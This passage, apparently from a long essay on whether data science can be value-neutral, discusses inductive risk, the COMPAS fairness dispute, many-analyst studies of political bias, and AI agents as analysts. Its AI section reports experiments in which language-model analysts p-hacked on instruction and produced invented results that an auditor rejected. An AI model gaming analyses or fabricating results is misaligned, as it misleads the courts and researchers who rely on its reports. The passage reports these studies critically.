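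Karaca concludes that modellers have to make social value judgements, because the data do not determine how to weight the errors. Someone does have to make that judgement, even if the weights are equal, but it need not be the modeller. Karaca wants modellers to assess the risk by the intended users' values, and a team could ask the hospital for its ratio before training starts. A defender of the value-free ideal can accept all of this, as long as the weights are used only to decide whom to label and nobody presents the labels as plain findings about who has cancer.

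### Leaving the decision to others

The main reply to Rudner is that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should instead report how probable the hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do.

In Jeffrey's example, a batch of polio vaccine may contain live virus. A doctor wants to know whether to give it to a child, and a vet whether to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child. If the scientist gives a single verdict of safe or unsafe, it will be wrong for one of them. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each combine it with how bad their own mistakes would be.

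Risk scores fit this example well because, as Johnson notes, a judge could use the same score to decide on bail or to decide who should get help to stay out of trouble. If failing to help a future reoffender is 19 times as bad as wasting a place on a support programme, the programme should take everyone whose risk is above 5%. A defendant with a 30% risk would get a place, even if the court required 50% before detaining anyone. A label such as "high risk" hides this difference. Jeffrey's argument is therefore a good reason for the team to give courts probabilities instead of labels, whether or not doing so makes the team's work value-free.

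Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities either. This answer is plausible for a person, who can be fairly confident of something without deciding to be, but less plausible for a team with a product. The computer may calculate 30% without accepting any hypothesis, but the team has to decide that the model is good enough to give to a court, and that decision could be a harmful mistake.

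Jeffrey did not think he had solved the problem. He listed "great difficulties" with his own view, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable. He also pointed out that physics books state laws without giving their probabilities. He considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties and conceded that the difficulties might be fatal. Harvard and Winsberg therefore reject the common reading that Jeffrey claimed to have rescued the value-free ideal. He had argued that scientists do not accept hypotheses, but left open whether they could supply probabilities without using values.

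According to Harvard and Winsberg, whether scientists can report probabilities without value judgements depends on what probabilities are. Some philosophers have hoped for a logic that would give the one correct probability for any hypothesis and body of evidence. If it existed and scientists could apply it perfectly, they could report probabilities without any value judgement, but no real team is close to being able to do this. Others regard a probability as a person's degree of belief, which may start almost anywhere so long as it obeys the mathematical rules. People don't decide what they believe, but they do decide whether to tell a court about it, and they may be tempted to adjust the number to influence the court. On this view a team can still report its probabilities honestly, but two honest teams may report different numbers.

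Philosophers still disagree about whether Rudner or Jeffrey was right. Henschen (2021) argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Rudner's recent supporters, including Douglas, have failed to refute Jeffrey. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy-makers, arguing that they have practical reasons to make value judgements when they communicate their results. These positions are partly compatible, since a pure researcher might avoid judgements that an adviser can't. A team that supplies scores to a court is more like an adviser than a pure researcher.

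### Hedged claims and an ideal reasoner

Gregor Betz's version of the reply does not require exact probabilities. He thinks scientists can avoid contested value judgements by stating their uncertainty and weakening their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* describes several of his strategies, such as making a claim conditional on an assumption or presenting more than one interpretation of ambiguous data. The reoffending team might report that a defendant's risk is between 20% and 45%, assuming policing stays the same.

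This helps a judge whose threshold is outside the range. Someone who would detain people only above 50% can release the defendant, and someone running the support programme can offer a place. But a judge with a threshold of 30% learns very little. The team could narrow the range to make it more useful, at a greater risk of being wrong, or widen it to reduce that risk.

Betz's main example of successful hedging is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that even the IPCC has to "translate" claims. Courts have the same difficulty, because someone has to explain a range to a busy judge, and a short explanation will emphasise some errors over others.

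*To Hedge or Not to Hedge* nevertheless defends hedging when the unhedged claim depends on standards that the public does not share. This applies to the courts, where prosecutors and public defenders disagree about how bad a false alarm is. Neither side has to accept a "high risk" label that depends on the other's view, but both have more reason to accept the risk estimate behind it.

Dressel tests Rudner's argument on the perfect scientist Rudner imagined, who puts the progress of science first, knows all the available evidence and reasons without bias. When deciding, for example, whether to use a certain model in a study, this scientist gives a weight T to the scientific consequences and 1 − T to all the others. If T is 1, the effects on society get no weight, and the scientist can still make a decision. Dressel concludes that, despite inductive risk, even a momentous scientific choice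 need not depend on non-epistemic values.

A critic could say that setting T to 1 is itself a value judgement, because it assumes that the effects on society don't matter. Dressel replies that it assumes only that scientists are allowed to ignore these effects, which the value-free ideal already says. He compares scientists to a funding agency, which is allowed to ignore how a rejection affects an applicant's career but not to set out to damage it. Dressel still thinks that the perfect scientist *should* sometimes consider the effects on society, and that scientists can do this without wishful thinking or taking decisions away from other people.

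So Rudner's argument does not prove that neutral inference is impossible in principle. But Dressel's solution does not work for the threshold in court. The scientist can set T to 1 because the scientific consequences of choosing a model, such as new lines of research, are enough to base the choice on. Detaining a defendant has no scientific benefit to weigh, so if the team ignores what happens to defendants and victims, it has no basis for choosing any threshold.

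### What goes into a calibrated score

Jeffrey's reply is most attractive if the team can produce a score free of value judgements and let others decide how to use it. Many teams aim for a calibrated score, which means that among people with a score of 30%, about 30 in 100 reoffend. Calibration is an epistemic standard that the team can check against the records.

Different tools can be calibrated and still give the same defendant different scores. Suppose 30% of all defendants reoffend. A tool that gives everyone a score of 30% is perfectly calibrated. So is a tool that uses more information to divide defendants into two equal groups, with risks of 10% and 50%. If courts detain people above 40%, the first tool detains nobody and the second detains half of them. The second is more informative, which is an epistemic reason to prefer it. But if its extra information comes from the criminal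 records of defendants' parents, the state may have a moral reason to forbid it.

Choosing data can also involve judgements about error. Sullivan, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, discusses research on racial bias in American police stops. The research relied on each officer's perception of the driver's race, and the researchers suggested that it might be more accurate to ask the drivers or have someone else judge from their licence photographs. A study that wrongly found no bias could prevent a needed reform, so Sullivan thinks that deciding whether the data are good enough involves inductive risk. A defender of value-neutrality might reply, as with counts of arrests and convictions, that the researchers only need to state which method they used. This is a good reply if readers notice the statement, but it does not help a court using a score that depends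 on a thousand such decisions.

Sullivan also compares two image classifiers built in much the same way. One distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles. The other supposedly detects people's sexual orientation from their faces, and its makers offered it as support for a theory about the effect of hormones before birth. Sullivan argues that the second needs much stronger evidence, because people have used theories about faces and character to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people face discrimination around the world. But the example is an imperfect test of the argument, because a researcher who ignored the social consequences would also have demanded more evidence for the second. Doctors already had good evidence that a mole's appearance matters, while the link between faces and sexual orientation was scientifically controversial.

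The loss function is harder to defend as purely epistemic. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* (2025) shows that several standard loss functions correspond to different assumptions about unknown error costs. Averaging the cost of mistakes over every threshold from 0% to 100%, with each threshold equally likely, gives squared error. That assumption would be odd for a court that will never detain anyone with a predicted risk below 20%. Such a court would prefer a model that was very accurate above 20%, even if it was vague about the people below.

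This effect is limited. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, training with squared error or with cross-entropy, another common loss function, gives the same correct probabilities. The choice between them matters when the model is too simple or the data too sparse to get everyone's probability right. The choice therefore resembles the uses of values that Douglas permits, whose influence weakens as the evidence improves.

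Someone also has to decide when to stop testing. Harvard and Winsberg discuss an imaginary scientist in 1925, when most people thought it improbable that smoking caused cancer. The scientist can predict that a large study would change that probability, but not in which direction. Deciding whether to fund the study therefore affects what scientists believe, and that decision depends partly on how much people care about smokers' health. Menon and Stegenga's version of the ideal allows this, which is fair as long as the team says how little it has tested. Once a number is in a model, however, people may forget how it got there. Harvard and Winsberg quote a health economist who devised some modelling assumptions with a colleague in a week, to meet a deadline, and still saw people in another country using them.

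So a score can be much freer of value judgements than a flag, but every team that produces a score has to decide which errors to worry about. Those decisions may hardly change the score when the records are plentiful and the score is accurate across its whole range. But if the records are sparse, a judge who is given only "30%" is seeing a number that partly reflects the team's choices.

### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

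People who agreed on the costs of errors might still disagree about how to spread the errors between groups. The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that judges across the United States used to assess defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 uses of it and checked whether police had rearrested the defendants within two years. According to Johnson, COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate for white defendants. It more often mislabelled white defendants as low risk when they went on to reoffend.

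Many people concluded that the tool was biased, but further research showed that the matter was more complicated. There are at least three reasonable things to compare between groups:

- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool nevertheless flags.
- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who reoffend whom the tool fails to flag.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

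Johnson credits Alexandra Chouldechova, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, with proving in 2016 that measures of this kind conflict. A short calculation shows why. Let p now stand for a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying these gives the share of the group that the tool wrongly flags. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives

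FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false-positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are trivial, such as a tool that never raises a false alarm. The table gives an example with 1,000 people in each group, a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
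| Of these, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, flagged | 200 | 120 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In both groups, 60% of flagged people reoffend, and the tool fails to flag 40% of the people who reoffend. But among people who would not reoffend, those in Group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged for detention as those in Group B.

The team could reduce Group A's false-positive rate to 17%, but if it kept the PPV at 0.6 in both groups, the tool would have to miss about 74% of the people in Group A who reoffend, compared with 40% in Group B. Alternatively, the team could raise Group B's false-positive rate to 40%, leaving the miss rates unchanged. Then only 39% of Group B's flagged members would reoffend, compared with 60% of Group A's, and the tool would flag 160 more people who would not reoffend.

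The result applies to any way of making these decisions, including human judgement, so a court that scrapped the tool would still face the same conflict but would no longer have the figures that show it.

### Why mathematics cannot choose the measure

The theorem shows that the measures conflict, but not which should take priority. Each matters most to someone in a different position. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly flagged. A judge wants to know how often flags are right, and a potential victim cares about how often people who will reoffend go unflagged. Deciding whose concern comes first requires a view about what courts owe each person.

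The threshold formula doesn't settle the matter either. If the harm of a false alarm is the same whoever suffers it, and the harm of a miss is too, the formula gives one threshold for everybody. A group with a larger share of people above that threshold will tend to have a higher false-positive rate, even if every individual estimate is correct. To equalise the rates, the team would usually need a different threshold for each group, so the tool might flag one defendant with a 30% risk but not another with the same risk.

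Some people think the thresholds should differ for Black and white defendants. Johnson cites an argument by the philosopher Clinton Castro that the American criminal justice system already burdens Black people disproportionately. Suppose that a false alarm is therefore twice as bad for a Black defendant as for a white one, while a miss for either is four times as bad as a false alarm for a white defendant. The thresholds become 33% for Black defendants and 20% for white defendants, so a Black defendant with a 30% risk would go home and a white defendant with the same risk would not. Even if both sides accept every number in the table, opponents can object that courts should treat people with equal risks equally.

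They may also dispute the numbers, since the base rates count rearrests and so reflect any bias in policing. Suppose 60 of Group A's 300 apparently correct flags involve rearrests for conduct that police would have overlooked in Group B. By the standard police apply to Group B, only 240 of Group A's 500 flags would be correct, so its PPV would be 48% rather than 60%. The groups' equal predictive values would then partly result from unequal policing. This empirical objection matters whichever fairness measure someone prefers.

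In a 2019 paper, James Johndrow and Kristian Lum responded to this problem with a method that gives Black and white defendants the same distribution of predicted risks. They chose this standard because nobody has reliable data on who actually commits crimes, and they left it to "policymakers and ethicists" to judge the choice. Johnson welcomes their openness but doubts that the standard works for every group. Women commit fewer crimes than men, so giving both the same distribution of scores would overstate women's risk. ProPublica had found a similar problem in COMPAS, which was 19.4% more likely to give women a higher score than men when other factors were the same.

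A defender of neutrality can accept that mathematics doesn't determine which measure to use, and reply that the client or the law should decide, not data scientists. On this view, the theorem is a good example of what Weber wanted from science. The team can tell a legislature that it can't have all three kinds of equality, show what each option would sacrifice, and build whichever version the legislature chooses.

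This is a strong reply, and it answers Johnson's objection that most algorithms sort people automatically instead of reporting probabilities to an official. Somebody must set the threshold in advance, but that person can be a legislator. The reply also explains why the COMPAS dispute does not refute the value-free ideal, because the dispute was mostly about what courts should do with uncertain predictions, which the ideal never covered.

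The reply requires the client to make a real choice. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, described assessment in its user guide as the first of five steps and left users to interpret the results. But Johnson cites research which found that risk scores sway judges' rulings and often increase sentencing disparities for marginalised groups. A judge who defers to the score has in effect handed the decision back to the company. If the legislature has not specified a measure, the programmers have to use some threshold and weighting, and they may keep the software's defaults. The team is also likely to be the first to know that the measures conflict. If the two groups in the table are the same size, the tool classifies 68% of people correctly overall, and a legislature that has seen only that figure has not chosen between 40% and 17%.

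## Whether analysts' backgrounds and politics show in their results

Green's argument against neutrality starts from the claim that data scientists' backgrounds, values and interests influence their work. If this influence extends to their results, researchers should be able to detect it, for example by giving people with different politics the same data and question. The claim would gain support if each side's answers tended to favour its own politics, even among people with similar training and skills, and lose support if a large study found no such tendency.

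Analysts can reach very different answers for reasons unrelated to politics, such as the methods they happened to learn, so disagreement alone does not show that politics influenced their results. A small study can also miss a real link between politics and results. And because researchers cannot assign political opinions at random, any link they find could come from another difference between analysts with opposing views.

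### How far analysts disagree

Many-analysts studies measure disagreement by having independent teams answer the same question with the same data. In the best-known one, from 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. According to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

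Albert Menkveld and colleagues later ran a larger study, in which 164 teams tested six hypotheses about trading on a financial market. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, report that the middle half of the teams' estimates covered a range about as wide as the standard error of a single estimate. A standard error measures the uncertainty from limited data. Someone who read only one team's report would therefore not see that the team's choice of methods added a similar amount of uncertainty.

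Some of this disagreement may come from teams answering different questions. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, argue that the red-card teams got different results mainly because the research question was unclear. For example, one team might ask whether players with dark skin receive more red cards, while another asks whether referees treat two otherwise identical players differently. These questions can have different correct answers, so the teams' results could differ without contradicting each other.

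None of this shows that politics was responsible. Bertran and colleagues note that in the red-card study and a later one on immigration, analysts' beliefs about the hypothesis were not strongly associated with their results. But believing a hypothesis is true is different from wanting it to be true for political reasons, and analysts in the immigration study had also been asked about politics.

### Seventy-one teams and one question about immigration

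Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke began recruiting researchers for the immigration study in 2018. They wanted to know whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as pensions, healthcare and unemployment benefits. Before the analysis, each researcher said whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams then reproduced an earlier study of 17 European countries, which had found no effect, and extended it as they thought best.

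In all, 158 researchers in 71 teams submitted 1,253 statistical models. Many of the estimates were close to zero, but some were large. The estimate at the 10th percentile was that a rise in immigrants' share of the population from, say, 10% to 11% reduced support for social programmes by about seven percentage points. The estimate at the 90th percentile was that the same rise increased support by about five points.

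In 2022 the organisers concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the variation. Breznau has since argued the opposite with Borjas in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026). They classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and nine as anti-immigration. So few researchers wanted tougher immigration laws that a team usually counted as anti-immigration if it had one such member.

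They found that pro-immigration teams' estimates were higher than anti-immigration teams' by 0.085 (standard error 0.031), after adjusting for team size, academic disciplines, statistical skill and experience with the topic. This means that the two groups' estimates of how much each extra percentage point of immigrants changes public support differed by 8.5 percentage points. The average anti-immigration team was at the 16th percentile of the adjusted estimates and the average pro-immigration team at the 63rd.

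Borjas and Breznau say the organisers missed this because their analysis compared teams that had made the same modelling choices. If politics affects results by affecting those choices, this comparison removes the effect the organisers were looking for. Similarly, if cautious drivers tend to avoid the motorway, comparing only drivers who took the same route would give the wrong answer about whether cautious drivers arrive later. This criticism of the 2022 analysis is sound, whether or not politics does affect results.

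Borjas and Breznau attribute most of the gap to five choices:

- whether to combine people's answers about different programmes into one score
- whether to measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by the number of people arriving each year, minus those leaving
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for similarities between people surveyed in the same country and year
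- whether to include every country in the survey
- whether to include the 2016 survey as well as earlier ones.

A competent researcher could defend either option for each choice, and no single choice made much difference, but the combinations did. The teams used 58 combinations. Only anti-immigration teams used the ones that gave the lowest estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used the ones that gave the highest. To see how much the combinations mattered, Borjas and Breznau replaced each estimate with the average for its combination. The gap between the two groups was then 0.058, or 68% of the original. With another way of measuring a team's politics, the figure was 54%.

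These percentages may be too high. If only one or two teams used a combination, its average is just the average of those teams' results. That average would reproduce much of the gap even if something else, such as a coding mistake, had caused their unusual estimates.

The study also offers some evidence on whether other researchers could have noticed the problem. Participants reviewed descriptions of one another's models without knowing who had designed them or what results they gave. On average, they rated moderate teams' models 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, anti-immigration teams' close to the mean, and pro-immigration teams' 0.33 below it. But as Borjas and Breznau acknowledge, the reviewers may just have preferred conventional designs, and an unconventional one could be closer to the truth.

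### How politics could affect an honest analysis

Nobody recorded which models the teams tried and abandoned, so the study can't show whether anyone deliberately looked for an answer they liked. Borjas and Breznau suggest the more innocent explanation that research takes time, and people may stop looking for alternatives when they find a result that makes an appealing story.

In an experiment run during recruitment for research jobs at a large international economic organisation, candidates took a programming test in which a simple coding mistake led at random to either an expected or an unexpected result. They were almost 20% more likely to find the mistake when the result was unexpected. People who check surprising results more carefully than unsurprising ones will tend to end up with what they expected, without intending to mislead anyone.

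This explanation doesn't fit the immigration study perfectly, because it is about what people expect, while Borjas and Breznau's finding is about what researchers might want. Researchers who favoured immigration were about as likely as others to expect it to reduce support for social programmes (the correlation was −0.08). Those expectations did not significantly predict a team's results, and adjusting for them barely changed the gap.

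It isn't obvious which result a supporter of immigration would want. Borjas and Breznau treat higher support for social programmes as the pro-immigration answer, because social scientists regard such support as a sign of social cohesion. But a reader commenting on *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a newsletter post about the dispute, pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for the welfare state. A team of such libertarians might have hoped for the opposite result. The study would have been a better test if it had asked researchers which result they preferred.

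### The dispute over four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the published numbers but concluded that the association depends on a coding error. The way Borjas and Breznau coded their variables effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, and those estimates contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl corrected the coding, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

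The four teams were still in the dataset, but the adjustment for academic discipline removed their influence on the estimated effect of politics. Suppose only one team pairs an economist with a psychologist, and the model gives that combination its own adjustment. The adjustment will match the team's average result exactly, whatever that result is, and the model will have no team with the same combination but different politics to compare it with. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that the effect disappears when the disciplines are defined so that the four teams influence the estimate.

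Auspurg and Brüderl have two further objections. The first is that Borjas and Breznau measured the outcome and weighted the models differently from the 2022 paper, and that using the earlier methods also makes the effect indistinguishable from zero. The second is that the association appears only after adjusting for discipline. Borjas and Breznau report in their *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026) that the unadjusted gap was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.03, which is not significant, and that adjusting for discipline alone doubled it to 0.10.

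Adjusting for discipline can legitimately reveal a link between politics and results. Suppose sociologists are more favourable to immigration than political scientists, but also prefer methods that give lower estimates. The two tendencies would partly cancel out in the raw data, and only a comparison within each discipline would show the effect of politics. Borjas and Breznau argue that disciplines teach different methods and may attract people with different politics. Auspurg and Brüderl reply that a link that appears only after adjustment is rare and often indicates a badly specified model, so anyone who relies on one should explain why discipline would hide it, which takes more than saying that disciplines differ.

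In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and say that their critics have presented no new evidence that warrants a correction. In a preprint of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) also suggest that Auspurg and Brüderl may be biased themselves, because they have checked more than ten studies and found every one fragile. This argument is weak because people who check others' work may choose studies that already look doubtful. It also has no bearing on whether the four teams affected the estimate.

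In *The new rule in economics* (Gelman, 2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman criticised the authors for marking results with a star at the 10% significance level, instead of the more usual 5%, and for raising the limit to 20% in their reply. Some readers answered that 10% is a common convention in economics, and the main result of 0.085 was significant at 5% anyway. Gelman also makes a broader, more useful argument that the data are noisy and researchers should admit it, because even a noisy estimate is some evidence about the direction of an effect, provided nobody has selected it for being favourable.

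The study is therefore weak evidence that politics affected the teams' results. But nine anti-immigration teams are too few for the reanalysis to rule out an effect. Borjas and Breznau accept that their sample was small, that the experiment wasn't designed to test for ideological bias, and that some opponents of immigration may have hidden their views from the organisers.

There is much stronger evidence that defensible choices can change an answer, and this dispute is an example. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of their analysis and found an effect that was significant at the 10% level in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions and found a significant effect in only three, which were Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants. Both pairs analysed the same 1,253 estimates but disagreed about which analyses were reasonable.

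Political scientists are having a wider argument about this. The Loop's *Assessing the degree and drivers of sensitivity in political science* describes an exercise that covered three topics, including trust in institutions, and counted how often each possible influence had a significant positive or negative effect across a huge set of models. Auspurg objected that researchers should consider only the models they can justify. In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answer that people disagree about which models are justified, and that a type of model she recommends can increase bias. So publishing every reasonable analysis may not end an argument, but it will show readers where the disagreement is.

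These findings don't refute the value-neutrality thesis. When several methods are equally good by epistemic standards, a team must choose between them on some other basis, but that could be habit, a teacher's advice or a software default. Political preferences can also affect the result through such choices, so the team working on reoffending has a reason to explain its choices even if nobody suspects its motives.

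### Do different engineers build different biases?

Heterodox Academy, an organisation that promotes diversity of viewpoint in universities, cites the immigration study to argue for research teams whose members hold different views on divisive issues. The study did not test whether politically mixed teams do better, so it would be a poor basis for this advice even without the reanalysis. If politics did not affect the results, there may also have been no political bias for a mixed team to correct.

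An earlier experiment is more informative about mixed teams, though it concerned engineers' demographic backgrounds rather than their politics. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine-learning engineers write programs to predict people's mathematics test scores from the kind of biographical information found on a job application. About four fifths of the engineers were taking an intensive university course, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. Each program then predicted scores for 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew.

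The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

| Group | Training data | Additional help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biased | None |
| 2 | Unbiased | None |
| 3 | Biased | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| 4 | Biased | The reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the data |

The biased data had a sample-selection problem, meaning that the people in the records were not typical of those the program would assess. An employer has this problem if it has test scores only for people it hired. The researchers also varied the engineers' financial incentives. To check for discrimination, they had the programs assess pairs of candidates who differed only in gender.

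Biased data was the main cause of biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who had it spent longer on the task and responded more to incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The guide helped engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice, and their programs did worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

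Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. The test measures how readily people associate men with careers. The result is early, and the researchers said it should not be taken as final. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the study provides little evidence about those groups.

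The result is also weak evidence against standpoint theory, because the organisers had already chosen the task and the data. Social position might matter more when those choices are made, for instance by prompting someone to ask who is missing from the records. The experiment does suggest that once a company has chosen a target and a biased dataset, getting better data will improve fairness more than changing who writes the program.

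Engineers from the same demographic group nevertheless tended to make similar errors, especially if they were the same gender. Programs written by two men were more likely to be wrong about the same people than programs written by a man and a woman, so averaging predictions across genders improved accuracy.

The reason is mathematical. Suppose two programs' errors are equally variable, with variance σ², and have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

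σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2.

Averaging reduces the variance by only 10% if ρ is 0.8, but by 40% if ρ is 0.2. This works even if both engineers are equally biased, so a company can have a good reason to recruit a mixed team without believing that one group of people is more objective than another.

Averaging can't remove an error that both programs share. If biased data lead both to underestimate women's scores by ten points on average, the combined predictions will also be ten points too low on average. A mixed team might find such an error by discussing the data, but the experiment did not test that, because the engineers worked alone and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards.

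### Handing the analysis to AI

An AI agent (a language model that can write and run code by itself) may not be a more neutral analyst than a person, even though it has no vote and no career to protect. Language models' answers to political questions often lean toward one side, and Borjas and Breznau warn that an AI system's output may reflect its creators and training data. They also expect AI to make it much easier for ideologically motivated researchers to search for a statistical model that supports their views.

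Bertran and colleagues tested something close to this. They gave AI analysts three datasets, each with a hypothesis and an exact statement of the quantity to estimate. One was the red-card data, another came from an experiment on whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and the third was a long-running survey of American voters. The researchers ran four language models almost 5,000 times in all and varied the "persona", by which they meant the wording of the instructions. They gave one group of analysts neutral instructions, told a second that the hypothesis was plausible, and told a third that it was implausible. They told a fourth group to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis within conventional practice, and openly encouraged a fifth to p-hack, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result.

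The share of analysts who concluded that the data supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with encouragement to p-hack than with the sceptical instructions. These figures don't measure the effect of political opinions, since none of the personas had any, or the effect of expectations. Telling an analyst that the hypothesis was plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. Asking for a particular answer mattered much more, as one would expect from an assistant that follows instructions.

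The experiment has an advantage over the studies of human teams because the researchers could assign the personas at random, whereas nobody could randomly assign people's views on immigration. The instructions must therefore have caused the differences.

A second AI system audited each analysis and rejected a third of them, for faults such as invented results. It rejected 57% of the analyses from the p-hacking group and 21% from the sceptical group. Removing the rejected analyses narrowed the gap between the personas but did not close it. An auditor can reject an analysis that breaks the rules, but if somebody runs twenty analyses that all follow the rules and reports only the most convenient, the auditor can't detect this from the reported analysis. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the full range of results along with the instructions they gave the AI. That would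 help with honest researchers, but a company that wanted to mislead a court could leave out the runs it disliked.

Gao and Xiao studied how much AI analysts disagree when nobody is pushing them towards an answer. They gave 150 Claude agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6, ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the American stock market. One of their six questions was whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and typically found that it had risen by about 6% a year. The other sixty counted shares and found that it had fallen by almost 5% a year. Both answers were right, because the price of a share had roughly doubled. The choice between dollars and shares accounted for 95% of the variation in the estimates.

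The agents hardly disagreed when the question left less room for interpretation. Gao and Xiao defined the "quoted spread", a measure of trading costs, as the difference between the highest price buyers were offering and the lowest price sellers were asking. All 150 agents found that it had fallen by similar amounts. None of the agents' disagreement came from political motives. It came mostly from vague questions, much as Auspurg and Brüderl had argued about the red-card study.

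Agents running on the same model also tended to choose the same methods. To judge whether the market had become more efficient, 87% of the Sonnet agents measured autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used the variance ratio. All 150 agents estimated change over time by fitting a linear trend, which only 35% of Menkveld's human teams had done. Gao and Xiao's instructions may have encouraged this by asking for an average yearly change. Even so, running the same model many times is not like consulting many independent experts, and agreement among the runs may only reflect a shared tendency.

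Reviews and good examples help human researchers, but they worked less well for AI agents. In Menkveld's study, several rounds of feedback reduced the spread of the human teams' estimates by 47%. When AI reviewers criticised the agents' reports, many agents changed their methods, but the spread of their estimates stayed much the same. Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five reports with the highest ratings. On some questions the agents' estimates converged sharply, but mainly because the agents imitated the reports. The five reports used different measures of trading volume, and after reading them, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. The agents had no new evidence that their original measure was wrong.

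Companies have since replaced the models used in both experiments with more capable ones, so the exact figures may be out of date. But a better model still could not determine from trading records whether someone who asks about "volume" means dollars or shares, though it could point out the ambiguity and prompt the user to clarify.

AI analysts can still be useful for finding such ambiguities. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw a good reason. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the team's original result, which suggests that the team's unwritten choices made little difference. If the estimates had varied widely, the team would have known to describe its method more precisely.

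The reoffending team could use the same technique before its tool reaches a court. It could write down its method, have several different AI models repeat the analysis many times, and look for decisions that change the scores. Prosecutors and public defenders could then argue about those decisions before anyone knew which defendants each option would favour. Some decisions would be technical, such as how to treat missing records, but others would depend on what the court wants the score to mean, such as whether to count an arrest that never led to a conviction.

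## Whether practitioners should take political positions on their systems

Suppose the team that predicts reoffending has explained its technical choices, and prosecutors and public defenders both accept the scores as a fair summary of the records. One team member still believes that no court should jail people because of a forecast. Whether that person should say so in public is a question about neutrality of stance, and the team can't settle it by making the scores more accurate.

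People can combine any view about the role of values in inference with any view about whether practitioners should take political positions. Weber wanted researchers to keep politics out of their findings, but he thought taking a clear stand at a political meeting was a duty. Someone could also believe that values affect every threshold and loss function, yet want data scientists to stay out of politics because they already have more influence than voters gave them and campaigning would add to it.

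### Four kinds of act

Someone who says that data scientists should "take a position" on the tool could mean any of four things:

- stating its likely effects, for instance by telling the legislature how often it would flag people who would not reoffend
- refusing to build it
- campaigning against its use, in a newspaper or at a public hearing
- designing it for a political aim, for instance by choosing a threshold in order to reduce the prison population.

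Stating a system's effects is compatible with the value-free ideal and close to what Weber asked of scientists. Refusing to work on a system usually affects only the refuser's own labour, although a few irreplaceable specialists could block a policy by refusing together. Practitioners who campaign try to change a decision, but openly, and they leave the decision to somebody else.

Whether it is acceptable to design a system for a political aim depends largely on who knows about the aim. A team that builds a tool to reduce the prison population is carrying out public policy if the legislature asked for it, but is making policy itself if it quietly chose the tool's threshold for that reason. Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025), in *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, describe researchers who are open about their values. They interviewed 23 security researchers who study threats to people,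 such as activists and refugees, and who choose their work partly out of values such as care and justice. Those values need not distort the findings, because the threats refugees face are a matter of fact. But Usman and colleagues warn that American researchers will have to deal with political constraints to keep their funding.

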